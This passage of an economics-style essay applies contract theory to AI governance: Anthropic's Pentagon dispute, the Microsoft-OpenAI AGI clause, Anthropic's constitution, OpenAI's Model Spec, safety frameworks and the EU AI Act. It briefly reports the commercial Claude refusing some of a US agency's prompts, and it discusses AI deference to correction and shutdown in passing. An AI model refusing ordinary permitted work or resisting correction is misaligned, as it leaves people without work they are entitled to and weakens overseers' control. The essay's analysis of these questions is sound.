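Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive.

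Grossman and Hart's theory predicts that if the ruling stands, suppliers will invest less in products that only the Pentagon can use, for fear of hold-up. Suppliers that already expect to accept any lawful use have less to fear. It is too early to measure either effect.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the declaration of AGI

From the start, the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI provided for a change of control by licensing OpenAI's technology to Microsoft but excluding artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter does not specify how to count kinds of work or measure performance.

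Under its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI. Like the venture capital clauses that Kaplan and Strömberg studied, the contract made control depend on an event, but here one of the parties judged whether the event had happened. Declaring AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to the most valuable new models, so OpenAI had an obvious stake in the decision.

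The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had later added a financial test, tying AGI to systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. A profit figure is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, though judging whether a system is "capable of earning" that much still requires a forecast.

The board had made no declaration by the time the companies renegotiated in 2025. OpenAI wanted Microsoft's consent to a corporate restructuring, and Microsoft wanted access that would continue after AGI. They announced a settlement on 28 October 2025, which gave Microsoft a stake of about 27% in the restructured company and changed the clause in several ways:

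- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

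This fits Grossman and Hart's point that the possibility of a breakdown can affect the terms of a deal even if no breakdown happens. It also fits their prediction that parties who can pay each other will move a control right to where it does less damage. Microsoft had spent billions of dollars on computing capacity for OpenAI, and a one-sided declaration would have threatened its return on that spending. But the companies settled many other matters at the same time and keep most of the contract secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the clause was worth.

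The panel addressed the problem of OpenAI judging its own case, but it did not make the definition precise, so the experts would have had to decide what it meant. The announcement did not specify who would choose the experts, and the power to choose them would itself have been a residual control right.

The companies revised the agreement again in April 2026. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The main payments therefore now depend on a date rather than on a declaration of AGI.

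Battigalli and Maggi's model of writing costs offers one explanation for using a fixed date, since AGI is among the hardest conditions to describe. The drawback is that the date stays the same whatever the companies learn in the meantime.

### Published rules for models

Anthropic writes the constitution for Claude, and OpenAI writes the Model Spec. Each developer trains its models on its own rules and can change those rules, so neither document is a contract between equals. Businesses and users can adjust a model's behaviour only within the limits the developer sets.

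Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies mostly on Claude's judgment. Where the text needs interpretation, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given the text and Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions. If a business's instructions do not cover a request, Claude should lean towards helping within the spirit of those instructions.

Anthropic gives Claude a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. It wants these to apply only in flagrant cases and leaves uncertain ones to Claude's overall judgment. The prohibitions can never conflict because Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing to act, which a grid controller cannot do during a shortage.

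When the people and organisations that instruct Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something seriously unethical, but Anthropic asks it not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct or stop it. Anthropic is trying to train Claude to hold to this even when it is confident in its own reasoning, whereas deference in the off-switch model depends on the AI's doubt.

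OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions more explicitly. In its late-2025 versions, OpenAI's root rules come first, followed by system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally default guidelines that context can override. The model should follow the spirit as well as the letter of an instruction and infer what the person probably wants. If two root rules conflict, it should default to inaction. This rule is clear for one kind of gap, but it too depends on inaction being safe.

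Anthropic sought comments on its constitution from external experts and Claude models, and OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025 before changing parts of its Model Spec. Each company decided which suggestions to accept.

The division of authority resembles Aghion and Tirole's model. The system has real authority during a conversation because it must answer before anyone at the company can look at the case. The company keeps formal authority and uses it later, by retraining the model or rewriting the rules. The California court describes a small example from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The model's defaults decided these cases until Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

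The published rules may not cover every model. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and noted that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A customer with a specialised model therefore needs to know which rules apply when that model meets an uncovered case.

### Safety frameworks and the EU AI Act

In a safety framework, an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply at each threshold. Developers can usually amend their frameworks without anyone else's agreement.

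Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. The trust can influence the board by electing some of its members, but its right to be consulted does not allow it to veto changes.

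Two decisions in 2025, neither of which needed an outsider's permission, show how much freedom this leaves. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would deal with the problem through its usage rules and other measures. In September, Google DeepMind added a similar risk, harmful manipulation, to its own framework.

Competition can also lead a company to relax its promises. OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirmed that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledged the adjustment. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others went ahead.

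This fits the theory of relational contracts, because a promise to pause is more tempting to break when competitors are close behind. Anthropic's explanation is also consistent with a sincere change of mind about what reduces risk, and the amendment alone is not enough to determine which motive mattered more.

The EU AI Act gives outsiders a larger role. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has capabilities that create systemic risk. The European Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months in which either can block the change, and either can extend the period by another three. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a panel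 of independent scientists alerts it. The developer may argue against the classification, but the Commission decides.

The Act separately lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, which would probably cover the grid controller. The Commission can add a use if it falls within an area already on the list and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Adding a new area or banning a use outright requires ordinary legislation.

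Developers still decide a good deal under the Act. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code must also look for other risks. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it.

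This arrangement fits the argument that someone who represents the people a decision may harm should have part of the control. But the Commission's officials usually know less about a model than its developer does. A delegated act is also too slow to settle a case that arises overnight, though it can adjust a threshold between one generation of models and the next.

| Agreement | What the text settled | What it left open | Who could decide | What happened | Fit with theory |
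|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Two banned uses | Exceptions and checks on use | Anthropic on exceptions and new versions; the Pentagon on actual use and purchases | Talks failed; courts split; rehearing request pending in November 2026 | Fits dependence on whoever controls retraining; contradicts efficient renegotiation |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Licence and revenue share before AGI | Whether OpenAI had reached AGI | OpenAI's board, then also an expert panel | Fixed dates replaced AGI as the trigger for the main payments | Fits trading of control rights and the use of rigid terms |
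| Anthropic's constitution | A few absolute prohibitions and an order of priorities | Most individual cases | Claude at first, Anthropic finally | Anthropic consults others and amends the text itself | Fits the split between real and formal authority |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | A ranking of instructions | Unclear instructions and unlisted cases | The model at first, OpenAI finally | OpenAI surveyed the public and chose which changes to make | Fits the same split, with inaction as the default when root rules conflict |
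| Company safety frameworks | Listed risks and thresholds | New risks and changed conditions | Company leaders and boards | Companies added and dropped risks and relaxed a promise | Fits relational contracts under competition |
| EU AI Act | A computing threshold and listed uses | New models, uses and risks | The Commission, subject to objection by Parliament or Council; developers set their own risk criteria | Developers can contest a classification but cannot veto it | Fits control by a representative of outsiders, who may lack information |
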